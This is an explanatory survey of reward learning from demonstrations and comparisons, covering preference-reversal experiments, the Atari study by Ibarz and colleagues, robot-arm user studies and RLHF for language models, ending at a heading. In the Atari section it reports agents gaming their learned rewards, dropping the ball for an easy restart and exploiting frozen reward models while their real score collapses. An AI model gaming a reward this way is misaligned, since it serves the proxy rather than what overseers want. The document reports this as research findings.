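Many psychologists conclude more broadly that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already have. The answer then depends partly on which features of the options the question emphasizes. Tversky thought that the effect of how people are asked was perhaps the main empirical reason for this view.

Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who chose a likely bet over a long shot all three times. He priced the likely bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. As with the dirty pans, no single reward fits both his choices and his prices. A learner that counted the prices as three more comparisons would find three in favour of each bet and conclude that he was indifferent. Methods that fit one reward to both ratings and comparisons run the same risk whenever people weigh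 features differently in the two formats.

People may still have stable values. The experimenters deliberately paired bets of nearly equal worth, where a small change in emphasis can change which one a person favors. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that, under certain conditions, the same underlying scales of probability and value could account for both ratings and prices of gambles, if people added the two when rating and multiplied them when pricing. If they are right, a learner with a suitable model of how people answer each kind of question could recover those scales. It would still need a reason from outside the data to decide which way of combining probability and value should count as what the person wants.

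Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money and pressed them to remove the inconsistency between their choices and their prices. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter described a money pump, a series of trades that exploits the reversal. The student who priced the long shot at 550 points could buy it for that amount, swap it for the likely bet he preferred, and sell that back for 400, losing 150 points each round. The remaining two understood the argument but kept their answers, insisting that both their choices and their prices reflected how they really felt about the bets.

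## Atari agents trained on weak play and imperfect comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues built an agent that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, trained it on nine Atari games, and documented in unusual detail what went wrong. Weak demonstrations held the agent back in some games despite good comparisons, while in others the comparisons made it worse after it had learned well from demonstrations. Games suit this kind of study because they have a score, which the researchers blacked out on the agent's screen but could use afterwards to work out which signal had misled it.

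The study dates from 2018, and its game-playing results are long out of date. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes a 2020 agent that succeeded at 57 Atari games. The study's training pipeline has stayed relevant longer. Ouyang and colleagues later trained language models with the same sequence of imitation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lists the Atari study among the steps that led to this use.

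### The pipeline

The demonstrations came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), for which an expert game tester played each game three to nine times. The agent first learns to imitate this play and then plays by itself. An annotator watches pairs of clips from the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The answers are used to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. After a second round of practice on the demonstrations, the agent starts reinforcement learning using rewards from the reward model, while the annotator keeps comparing clips of the agent's latest play.

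A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which is about nine hours of work at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour. The demonstrations took far less time. The tester's five games of Private Eye took about twelve minutes in total.

The demonstrations continue to influence the agent after the first stage, because the training objective includes an imitation loss:

imitation loss = max over all actions a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, demonstrated action)

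Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The margin is 0 for the action the tester took and 1 for every other action. Suppose the agent values steering left at 5 and steering right at 5.5, and the tester steered left. The loss is then (5.5 + 1) − 5 = 1.5, and it reaches zero only when the agent values left at least 1 higher than any alternative. The loss is the same whether or not steering left was a good idea. Another part of the objective makes the same estimates fit the predicted rewards, so where the two parts conflict, the agent's estimates are a compromise.

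In some experiments, the demonstrations also shaped the reward model through automatic labels. A program paired each clip of the agent's early play with a random clip of the tester's and recorded the tester's as better, without anyone looking at either. This added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500. It is reasonable to assume that the tester plays better over whole games, since Hester and colleagues found that pure imitation fell short of the tester in every game. But the label can be wrong for a particular pair, for example if the tester misses the ball and the agent hits it.

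The table shows average scores in seven of the games. A program that read the score made all the comparisons used for these figures. The imitation scores are from Hester and colleagues, and the rest are from Ibarz and colleagues.

| Game | Game tester | Imitation only | Comparisons only | Both, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 100 | 85 |
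| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | No progress | 52,000 |

Combining demonstrations with comparisons generally helped. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agent trained on both beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

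### Games the tester played badly

Enduro is a racing game that awards points for speed. The tester averaged 641 points and never got more than 803, while an agent trained only on comparisons reached about 1,600. Adding the demonstrations and the automatic labels reduced that to about 1,200. Extra comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations work against the feedback because the agent easily outdrives the tester. The conflict seems to come from the tester's limited skill. The tester could not drive any faster, but the imitation loss trains the agent to copy every action as if it were correct.

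Results from Hester and colleagues suggest that the imitation loss can do this even when the reward is perfect. They trained agents on the real score, with no reward model. In Enduro, the agents averaged about 1,930 points when trained with demonstrations and 2,200 when trained without them. The difference is modest and each average covers only four runs, but it is in the same direction.

How weak a demonstration is depends on what the agent could learn without it. The comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 0 in Enduro after 5,500 comparisons. Demonstrations that scored 641 points would probably have helped an agent like that a great deal.

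In Breakout the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The best strategy is to open a gap at one side and send the ball through it, so that it bounces around behind the wall and destroys many bricks in a row. The tester, who averaged 38 points, never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues say that is why the automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout. The imitation loss seems less to blame, because the agents that Hester and colleagues trained on the real score did slightly better with demonstrations than without (308 against 275). But Breakout scores vary a lot from run to run, depending on whether the agent happens to discover this strategy, so neither result is very secure.

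Bad demonstrations don't always hurt an agent's performance. The tester lost at Pong by eight points on average, yet the agents won by about 19 with or without the demonstrations. Agents need very few comparisons from the program to learn Pong, which may be why the comparisons could outweigh the tester's example.

### Comparisons that hide the size of a reward

Private Eye is the reverse of Enduro. The tester played it very well, and pure imitation was already hard to beat. Adding comparisons made the agent much worse unless it also had the automatic labels. Human bias can't explain this, because a program made these comparisons from the game score.

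A more likely reason is that a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. Hester and colleagues note that one action in Private Eye can earn 25,000 points and another 10. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the size of a gap from how often the annotator gets the answer wrong, but a program that never errs gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100, as Ibarz and colleagues point out. The reward model can learn the difference only if other pairs include an intermediate reward. Private Eye also has long stretches without any points, so in many pairs neither clip scores and the program rates them equal.

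In Private Eye, the agent trained with the automatic labels scored about 52,000 points, more than the 42,500 of an agent trained on demonstrations and the real score. The labels that hurt in Breakout helped here because the tester deserved to be ranked first.

Seaquest, a submarine game, shows the same loss of information. The agent never learned to resurface, partly because the comparisons didn't convey how much more surfacing with rescued divers is worth than shooting enemies. Another cause was that the researchers had replaced the breaks between games with a small penalty, which the agent could make up by shooting for longer.

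In both games, the tester and the program had the same objective, the game's score. The demonstrations and comparisons trained the agent toward different behavior because the comparisons left out something important.

### What the human annotators rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with human contractors who had no experience with reinforcement learning, and asked them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model trained on their judgments sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the game then restarts with a ball that is easy to hit.

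In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous underground maze, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death. The agent became passive, which is an effective way to stay alive but scores no points. The contractors also tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, probably to encourage exploration, but the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless movements.

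Part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge comes from simple mistakes by the contractors, who mislabelled between 5 and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the program's comparisons, performance barely fell in most games, but it did fall in Montezuma's Revenge.

The preference for survival is a different kind of problem because it is consistent. It is also a sensible answer to the question the contractors faced. In a clip of less than two seconds, a death may be the only visible outcome, while the reward for taking a risk may come much later. The length of the clip therefore makes some features of good play more visible than others. The contractors may also have cared more about survival than points, which is reasonable for someone watching a character explore a maze. Ibarz and colleagues list a difference between the human's reward and the game's as a possible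 source of error, separate from mislabelling.

The human comparisons weren't always worse. In Beamrider, they led to higher scores than the program's comparisons did, probably because the contractors rewarded useful steps that didn't earn points. In Enduro, the reward model trained on human comparisons closely matched the game's score.

To test what happens without ongoing feedback, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit errors in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed. This persistent exploitation didn't occur when the comparisons continued during training, because an annotator could mark down each trick once the agent began to use it. But this works only if the annotator dislikes the trick, and a contractor who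 likes to see the ball hit will keep approving of the agent that drops it for an easy restart.

### Phasing out the imitation loss

Demonstrations can help early in training and get in the way later, so Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually phasing out the imitation loss. This improved performance in Enduro, as they had hoped, but in games where demonstrations are critical, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, performance fell as the loss faded. They gave no scores for this experiment and listed it among their unsuccessful ideas.

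Hester and colleagues' work helps explain the drop. Their agent practised on the demonstrations more often when it had more to learn from them. In the hardest games, including Montezuma's Revenge, it used them more as training progressed, because it kept reaching new screens where the tester's example was useful. A schedule that withdraws the demonstrations after a fixed period removes them when they are most useful to this kind of agent.

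The right schedule depends on whether the tester plays better than the agent, and nothing in the pipeline measures that. The researchers could check the game score, but someone training a robot to clean a kitchen has no score. People could have compared the tester's clips with the agent's later ones, but in the main experiments they compared only the agent's clips with each other. Ibarz and colleagues also tried asking for comparisons between two clips of the tester's play, which did not affect performance. Those comparisons could show which of the tester's moments were best, but not whether the agent had become better than the tester.

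### Who played and who judged

Nobody in this study gave both demonstrations and comparisons. One game tester produced all the demonstrations, a program made most of the comparisons, and contractors made the rest. Nobody asked the tester how they would like to drive in Enduro, so we don't know whether their driving conflicted with their own preferences. The study shows that a learner trained on both demonstrations and comparisons can fail when the two imply different behaviour. It provides no evidence that the two would differ within one person, as they did for the student drivers who rated replays of their own driving.

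The evidence from human comparisons is also the most limited. The researchers ran each experiment three times with the program's comparisons but only once with the contractors'. They inspected the labels and the agents' behaviour to explain why the contractors' reward models failed, but did not interview the contractors.

### Later games and simulations

The most direct way to avoid the Enduro problem is to stop assuming demonstrations are good. A 2019 method called T-REX takes imperfect demonstrations ranked from worst to best and learns a reward that explains the ranking. That reward can favour behaviour better than any of the demonstrations by extending the trend from worse to better. But the evidence from Atari is weaker than it sounds. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which reused the T-REX demonstrations, the weak players were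 snapshots of an agent at successive stages of training on the real score, and the score also supplied the rankings. Snapshots of an improving agent contain a trend that may be missing when a person loses at Pong the same way every time.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) avoids the problem another way. It keeps a simulated demonstration only if it scores higher than the agent's own clip from the same starting point. This filter would have removed most of the tester's Enduro driving once the agent improved, but it also requires access to the game's score.

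Other recent methods keep the assumption or strengthen it. LEOPARD, from *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, treats good demonstrations as better than anything the agent does now or later, whereas the automatic labels in the Atari study covered only the agent's early play. LEOPARD clearly outperformed the usual method of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons second in four simulated tasks, but the demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, so the assumption was nearly correct. If the demonstrations were the Enduro tester's driving, LEOPARD would keep ranking the agent's play below them even after the agent had surpassed them.

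In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) use comparisons to choose only among policies close to the imitated one. The radius of this permitted region is proportional to 1/√n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. They prove that this restriction makes learning from comparisons more efficient if the demonstrator is optimal. If the demonstrator is a 641-point driver, the region may exclude the 1,600-point policy, and collecting more demonstrations makes that more likely. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), which automatically generates comparisons from a supervisor's corrections, likewise assumes that the supervisor always knows and performs the best action, though it acknowledges that people often don't.

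In a recent simulation, Baur and colleagues tested a learner that combines several kinds of feedback, making one kind at a time noisier than the learner assumed. When the comparisons were too noisy, the learner kept about 90% of its usual performance in two small grid worlds. When the demonstration was too noisy, it kept only 38% in one and 50% in the other, even though it had a single demonstration and 64 comparisons, along with ratings and emergency stops. They call demonstrations "the structural weak point" of the method. A learner that assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator treats each slip as strong evidence about the reward. All the feedback was simulated, and the noise was random, so it resembles a clumsy player more than one who consistently misses the best strategy.

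The largest of these studies to use human feedback found no sign that demonstrations held the agent back. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained agents in a simulated playroom to follow spoken-style requests, such as putting a tissue roll in the bath. The agents first imitated people playing together. Human raters then watched recordings and made about five million marks showing where an agent made progress or went wrong. As in the Atari study, the team kept the imitation loss during reinforcement learning. The resulting agents succeeded 92% as often as people did, clearly better than agents trained by imitation alone, and they beat the average human player on some kinds of request.

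This plausibly went better than the Atari experiments for two reasons. People are good at picking up tissue rolls, so their demonstrations were worth keeping. The raters also saw each action as part of a five-minute episode with a stated goal, which makes it easier to tell progress from mere activity than in a 1.7-second clip. The team didn't set out to test either explanation.

Human comparisons have also continued to work in Atari games. *OPRIDE* (2026) had 15 people with gaming experience compare recorded play in five games, and its learning method outperformed the alternatives in all five. This result compares learning methods, so it doesn't settle whether experienced players, unlike the contractors, would reward scoring over hitting the ball.

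All of these studies treat distance from the best possible play as a failure. *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations* (2025) does not, because games benefit from opponents with varied styles. It trains agents on demonstrations known to be suboptimal, and an adjustable coefficient sets how far an agent may depart from the demonstrator's style to play better. One of its Mahjong agents overtook the top-ranked program on a public ladder. A studio that wants a rival who drives like a person might prefer an Enduro agent that keeps some of the tester's habits, even though it scores 400 points lower.

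## Robot arms that people can judge better than they can steer

In the Atari study, one person played and others judged. Some robot-arm studies ask the same person to demonstrate and judge, and people can be much better at judging. A typical research arm has seven joints, while a joystick has two axes. To carry a cup of coffee across a table, the operator has to adjust the cup's position, turn it upright, then fix its position again, correcting each error after it happens. Guiding the arm by hand avoids the joystick but is far more tiring than answering comparison questions. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) also includes people's cognitive limits among the reasons demonstrations to robots are often poor.

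So an operator who spills the coffee while steering the arm may not have meant to, but people can watch the arm carry two cups across a table and say which one stayed level.

### A rough guess, then comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a fused learner built around this difference. Palan and colleagues reasoned that a demonstration carries a lot of information, some of it wrong, whereas a comparison is more accurate but carries at most one bit. DemPref therefore estimates the reward roughly from demonstrations, then refines the estimate with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extended the method.

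DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that engineers have listed in advance. For a reaching task, the features are the hand's average distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. Only the weights are unknown:

r(A) = w · Φ(A)

Here Φ(A) lists the features of motion A, w lists the weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The learner starts by treating all weights within a fixed range as equally likely. After demonstrations D1, D2 and so on, its belief becomes:

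belief in w ∝ exp(β × [w · Φ(D1) + w · Φ(D2) + ...])

The learner first raises the probability of weights that give the demonstrations a high reward. It then shows the person pairs of motions and asks which one in each pair they prefer. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights w by the Bradley-Terry probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer.

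Bıyık and colleagues mostly set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, while their formula for comparisons is equivalent to setting it to 1. They assume that people are much worse at demonstrating than at choosing, so a few comparisons can overturn what a demonstration suggested. Their belief formula also leaves out the noisy-rational model's sum over alternatives, so the result doesn't depend on what else the person could have done.

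In simulations, a program with known weights supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. DemPref inferred the weights from one demonstration and 10 comparisons. A learner without demonstrations reached about the same accuracy after 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a moon landing and 20 with a simulated arm. The first two figures are puzzling because the paper also lists 25 comparisons for each run.

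Three demonstrations worked worse than one on the simulated arm, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of demonstrations on a robot that is hard to control. The damage can grow because the formula adds the demonstrations together, so three with the same fault favor the wrong weights three times as strongly as one. These robot studies document few failures of fused learners, and in this case a planning program, not a human, produced the demonstrations.

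### Fifteen people with a keyboard

Palan and colleagues also tested DemPref on a real seven-joint robot called Fetch. Fifteen people, six of them with some experience in robotics, steered its hand from a keyboard after practicing with the controls. Their task was to bring the hand close to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They then watched the robot attempt the task in a rearranged scene with each learned reward.

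Participants said the robot trained with DemPref did the task better than the one trained on demonstrations alone, and that they would rather use DemPref (p = .0201 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = .297), although several complained about the steering. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". Waiting may have offset some of the relief from steering, because the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each pair of motions, or about eleven minutes for all 15.

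DemPref may have won only partly because people judge better than they steer. Palan and colleagues think that poor steering played a part, but the robot trained on demonstrations alone did so badly that it surprised them. Often it didn't reach for the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test scene the block stood closer to the robot, so the penalty for going near the goal outweighed the reward for reaching it. Five expertly steered demonstrations in a single scene might have led to the same mistake.

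The difference between simulated and real users does suggest that steering mattered. The researchers chose these numbers of demonstrations and comparisons because the two systems then learned about equally accurate rewards from a simulated user. With real people, DemPref did better, as one would expect if their demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones. This evidence is weak, because the simulations measured the accuracy of the weights, while the participants judged behaviour in a new scene. The study also had no condition with comparisons alone, so we cannot tell how much the one demonstration contributed.

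Participants in the study also never compared their own demonstrations with other motions. Palan and colleagues had designed a version of DemPref in which the person ranks her demonstration alongside two computer-generated motions, and the top-ranked motion takes the demonstration's place in the next round. They tested this version only in simulation, where it helped most when the initial demonstration was poor. Using it with human participants would directly record how often people reject their own motion.

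### Comparisons that people can't answer

People's ability to judge is limited too. One participant in the Fetch study found it "tricky to understand/infer" what the comparisons were about. DemPref originally looked for pairs of motions for which it could not predict the person's choice. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical motions satisfy this criterion perfectly, although the answer is useless. They also give the example of a car owner being asked to choose between merging at 24.9 and 25.1 miles an hour.

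Their replacement criterion takes account of the person's uncertainty as well as the learner's:

value of a question = learner's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

A question comparing two identical motions now scores zero, because the person is as uncertain about the answer as the learner. Bıyık and colleagues tested the change with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with the real Fetch robot. Half of each person's 30 questions were chosen with the old criterion and half with the new one. People found the new questions easier in all three tasks (p < .005), and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. A comparison is more reliable than a demonstration only if the person can see a relevant difference between the two motions.

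### The best motion a person can manage

One can also keep the demonstrations and change what the learner assumes about them. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) assume that a person picks the best motion from her choice set, the set of motions she can produce. That motion may be far from the best possible. Learners usually assume, by contrast, that the choice set contains every motion the robot is capable of.

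As an invented example, suppose the arm can carry the coffee in five ways, which spill none of it, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. The learner starts with two equally likely rewards, one for a person who wants to spill as little as possible and one for a person who wants to spill as much as possible. As the amount spilled goes from none to all, the first reward falls from 0 to −1 and the second rises from 0 to 1. β is 4. The person tries to keep the cup upright, but the best she can do is spill three quarters.

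| Motions the learner thinks she can produce | Belief after one demonstration | Belief after three such demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 88% that she wants to spill | Over 99% that she wants to spill |
| Only spilling three quarters or all | 73% that she wants it upright | 95% that she wants it upright |

If all five motions are counted as options, she seems to have rejected three better ways to keep the coffee in the cup. If only two are counted, she chose the better one. Repeating the demonstration makes the learner more confident in either case, so more data will not correct a wrong set of options.

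Since the learner has to guess what a person can do, Jonnavittula and Losey recommend guessing too low. They prove that, if people always choose the best motion available to them, a learner that overestimates their ability can become certain of the wrong reward. A learner that underestimates it learns nothing in the worst case, which occurs when the learner assumes the person could only have produced the motion they did, so that motion fits every reward equally well.

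Waiting for people to demonstrate all the motions they can make doesn't work, because they are trying to show good ones. With two possible motions and a β of 5, the worse one has at most a 29% chance of appearing in 50 demonstrations. The method therefore generates alternatives from each demonstration: one with small random deviations, one that needs fewer joystick inputs, and one in which the joystick is held steadier. The person could probably have produced these motions with less care.

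Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint arm. The researchers made all three tasks impossible or very hard to demonstrate properly. The hand had to rotate to reach a bin behind an obstacle, but the students could control only its position. Random noise disturbed the arm while they tried to stack a marker, and moving the coffee cup across the table also tilted the cup. The students gave three to five demonstrations of each task.

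The standard learner, which assumed the students could demonstrate anything, reproduced their faults. The new method came closer to the intended reward and behaved better, and it also beat a version that used only the random deviations. The students rated it above both (p < .01). In effect, they rated a motion they could not produce above an imitation of the one they did. This is about as close as any of these arm studies comes to showing a conflict within one person, although the researchers had chosen what each task required.

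The method can also infer that people care about spilling when they don't, because the alternatives are mostly clumsier than the demonstration and tend to make it look careful. In the example with two motions, a person who wants the cup upright chooses the one that spills only three quarters of the cup 73% of the time, and an indifferent person chooses it 50% of the time. After seeing that motion, a learner that considered both explanations would lean towards thinking the person wants the cup upright, even if they were indifferent. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody is indifferent between two motions.

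### Demonstrations, corrections and rankings from the same people

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score motions using demonstrations, corrections and preferences together. In a correction, a person takes hold of the arm partway through a task and changes part of its motion. A program generates slightly deformed copies of each demonstration, and the network learns to score the original above them. It also learns to score each correction above both the motion it replaced and deformed copies of the correction, and to put ranked motions in the person's order. The training objective is the sum of the errors on all three kinds of feedback. Mehta and Losey assume that demonstrations are nearly optimal, but this training only requires them to be better than their slightly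 deformed copies.

Fifteen people, five for each of three tasks, taught a robot arm by guiding it with their hands. One task was to scoop with a cup and then pour. Each person taught the same task with four methods, giving six pieces of feedback for each method. The unified learner received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Two other methods each received six demonstrations, and a version of the Atari method received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

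People rated the unified learner as better at learning the task than all three alternatives. It also came measurably closer to the ideal motion than all three when the task was to keep away from the user. In the other two tasks, it clearly beat the Atari method and one of the methods that used only demonstrations. But people did not find it significantly easier to teach, and they were not significantly more willing to use it again than plain imitation (p = .353). The unified learner and plain imitation each took about ten minutes to train, while the other two methods took more than fifteen, so impatience may explain some of the ratings.

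The result supports collecting several kinds of feedback, but it doesn't show that they agree. If a participant tilted the cup while demonstrating and then ranked a level cup first, the summed objective would train the network toward both. The study measured where the robot ended up, not how often such conflicts occurred. In the simulations, one known reward generated all three kinds of feedback, so nothing would have made them conflict systematically.

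In the simulations, a rival method that learned from demonstrations and corrections misread the teacher in another way. Its only feature was the distance to the goal, so when the simulated person corrected the arm for passing over a laptop, the method treated the correction as information about the goal. With a complete list of features, it matched or beat the unified learner.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses only corrections, 876 of them from 120 people, but draws two kinds of evidence from them. A person who steps in is judging that the robot is going wrong, and she demonstrates something better when she moves it. The method assumes that the corrected motion is better than what the robot had planned, but not that it is the best possible. It also assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person stepped in.

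Wang trained one scoring function on when people intervened and another on how they moved the robot. The first predicted interventions well, and the second was particularly good at inferring the person's goal. Using both together did both jobs well, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Keeping the functions separate avoids forcing one reward to fit both kinds of evidence. But a program derived all the comparisons from the corrections, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have chosen their own corrected motion over a third one.

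### Skill or effort

An operator could spill a cup because she couldn't keep it level or because she didn't think it was worth the trouble. The robot should probably do better than she did in either case, but the two explanations imply different things about her reward. If she could have kept the cup level with thirty more joystick movements and chose not to, a level cup is worth less to her than avoiding those movements. If she couldn't have kept it level at all, her demonstration puts no upper limit on how much she values a level cup. The learner should therefore leave the level motion out of the options it assumes she had if she lacked the skill. If she was saving effort, it should include that motion and subtract a penalty for the effort of steering.

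Offering a bonus for keeping the cup level is probably the best way to tell them apart. It should improve the demonstration if she was saving effort, but do little if she was already doing her best. Practice and a better controller are less conclusive tests, because both make the motion easier to do well and also less tiring. It would help to let people practise until they stopped improving and only then offer the bonus, or to ask them after each attempt whether they could have done better.

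The user studies of DemPref, the limited choice set and the unified learner did not vary pay, practice or the controls within a single task. Palan and colleagues collected five demonstrations in a row from each person, which might have shown whether people improved or tired, but used them only to train the robot.

Jonnavittula and Losey have the best evidence for a skill limit because they imposed the limit themselves. A student who can't rotate the robot's hand won't manage it by trying harder. Their evidence shows how a skill limit affects a learner, but not how much of the clumsiness in ordinary demonstrations comes from one. Their method doesn't separate lack of skill from lack of effort either, since it generates some alternatives by assuming that people could have made fewer inputs and paid less attention.

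Mehta and Losey report a small observation that suggests effort isn't the whole explanation. When the learning method used only demonstrations, people were free to correct just part of the robot's motion. But after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they kept guiding it through the entire task, which was presumably more work.

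## Annotators who prefer model-written text to human-written text

Many people can tell which of two answers is better without being able to write the better one. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers training language models found that paid annotators often preferred a model's text to text people had written for the same purpose, including the kind of text the model was trained on. In most of these studies, the annotators had not written the human text they judged.

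### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 123,169 posts with such summaries and trained language models to imitate the summaries. They then trained some of the models further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to comparisons by hired labelers. The team released about 65,000 of these comparisons.

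Labelers preferred a small comparison-trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters, and about 70% for a larger comparison-trained model. Labelers gave full marks to 45% of that last model's summaries and 23% of the posters' summaries.

Posters wrote their summaries for people who could scroll up and read the rest, whereas the labelers judged how well a summary would inform someone who had not seen the post. One young man, who had had a girlfriend for three years but had never been on a date, asked for advice about a trip to the beach. His summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which is confusing on its own but clear enough to someone who has read the post. The model wrote that he was going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, and wanted tips. The labelers'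 preference for summaries like the model's does not show that the posters would have chosen them too.

Evaluators sometimes preferred the human-written text. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), they preferred summaries by InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on rankings, to human ones only 35% of the time. The paper's best method, which trained a model on summaries improved using written feedback, reached 51%, plus or minus five points.

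### WebGPT and Llama 2

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, came closer to a fair comparison of human and model writing. They trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and answer questions with quotations from its sources. Fifty-six contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, gave about 6,000 demonstrations of the task and made 21,500 comparisons between models' answers. The instructions for both jobs stressed nearly the same qualities, so writers and judges had similar aims.

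Nakano and colleagues' best system wrote 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Contractors preferred the chosen answer to a demonstrator's 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to the plain imitation model's 68% of the time. If both figures follow the Bradley-Terry formula, contractors would have preferred the imitation model's answer to a demonstrator's only about 37% of the time, so choosing among 64 answers seems to have put the system ahead of the demonstrators. The same pool of contractors wrote the demonstrations and compared the answers, but the paper does not report whether anyone judged an answer they had written themselves.

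The system did better against the highest-voted answers on Reddit, winning 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider this result less meaningful, partly because many questions there get only a few low-effort answers.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected 27,540 written examples for supervised fine-tuning, then compared 180 of them with samples from the model trained on them. The researchers were surprised to find that the model's answers were "often competitive" with the annotators', which suggested that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers than writing them. Meta went on to collect more than a million comparisons. The check is weak evidence about human preferences, because the researchers did the judging themselves and report neither a win rate nor any attempt to hide which text came from the model.

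### How selection beats imitation

A model trained only to imitate learns the whole range of what its writers produce. Meta's researchers note that even proficient annotators' writing varies a great deal, and that the model learns the worst of it along with the best. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation training doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. It can penalize a model as much for choosing a different synonym from the writer's as for inventing a fact.

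Suppose one in five written answers is poor and one in ten is excellent. A perfect imitator will produce them in the same proportions. If it writes four answers to each question and a judge who never errs chooses the best, the result is poor only when all four are poor, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% of the time. The result is excellent 34% of the time, or 99.9% of the time with 64 answers. Real reward models make mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. Reinforcement learning with a reward model also aims to produce better answers more often.

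Selection of this kind can make a model write much better than the average annotator, even if it has no skill that the best annotators lack. Meta's researchers believe that comparisons can also take a model beyond the best annotators, because it may try ways of writing that they would not think of and people can still recognise the result as good. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their 180 examples do not test it.

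Removing random variation from an imitation model's output is apparently not enough to make annotators prefer it to human-written text. In their final tests, Stiennon and colleagues had every model choose the most probable next piece of text at each step, which suppresses more erratic output. The large imitation model's summaries still lost to the posters' summaries more often than they won.

### What careful writing costs

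Writing an answer takes only somewhat more effort than judging one, at least for demanding questions. A WebGPT demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, because contractors comparing answers checked individual claims against the cited sources. Nakano and colleagues also paid by the hour, which gave demonstrators less reason to rush than a fixed fee per answer would have.

When workers have a reason to rush, some use a model instead of writing the text themselves. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier trained to detect machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The workers seem to have done this more to save effort than because they lacked the skill,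 though some may also have thought the model wrote better than they did. A developer who buys demonstrations on such a platform may therefore be training one model to imitate another, and a study that compares "human" text from the platform with model text may be comparing two models.

Better demonstrations can also solve part of the problem. Meta's team replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with a much smaller number that it had commissioned, and the resulting model improved notably. The team also found that the choice of annotation company could markedly affect the model.

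Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labelers' time on comparisons. A fair test would have required a similar amount of time on high-quality demonstrations and a model trained to imitate them, which they called "prohibitively expensive". Their study therefore shows that expensive comparisons improve on summaries that Reddit users wrote for free, but not whether comparisons or demonstrations give better results for the same money.

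### Model answers as demonstrations

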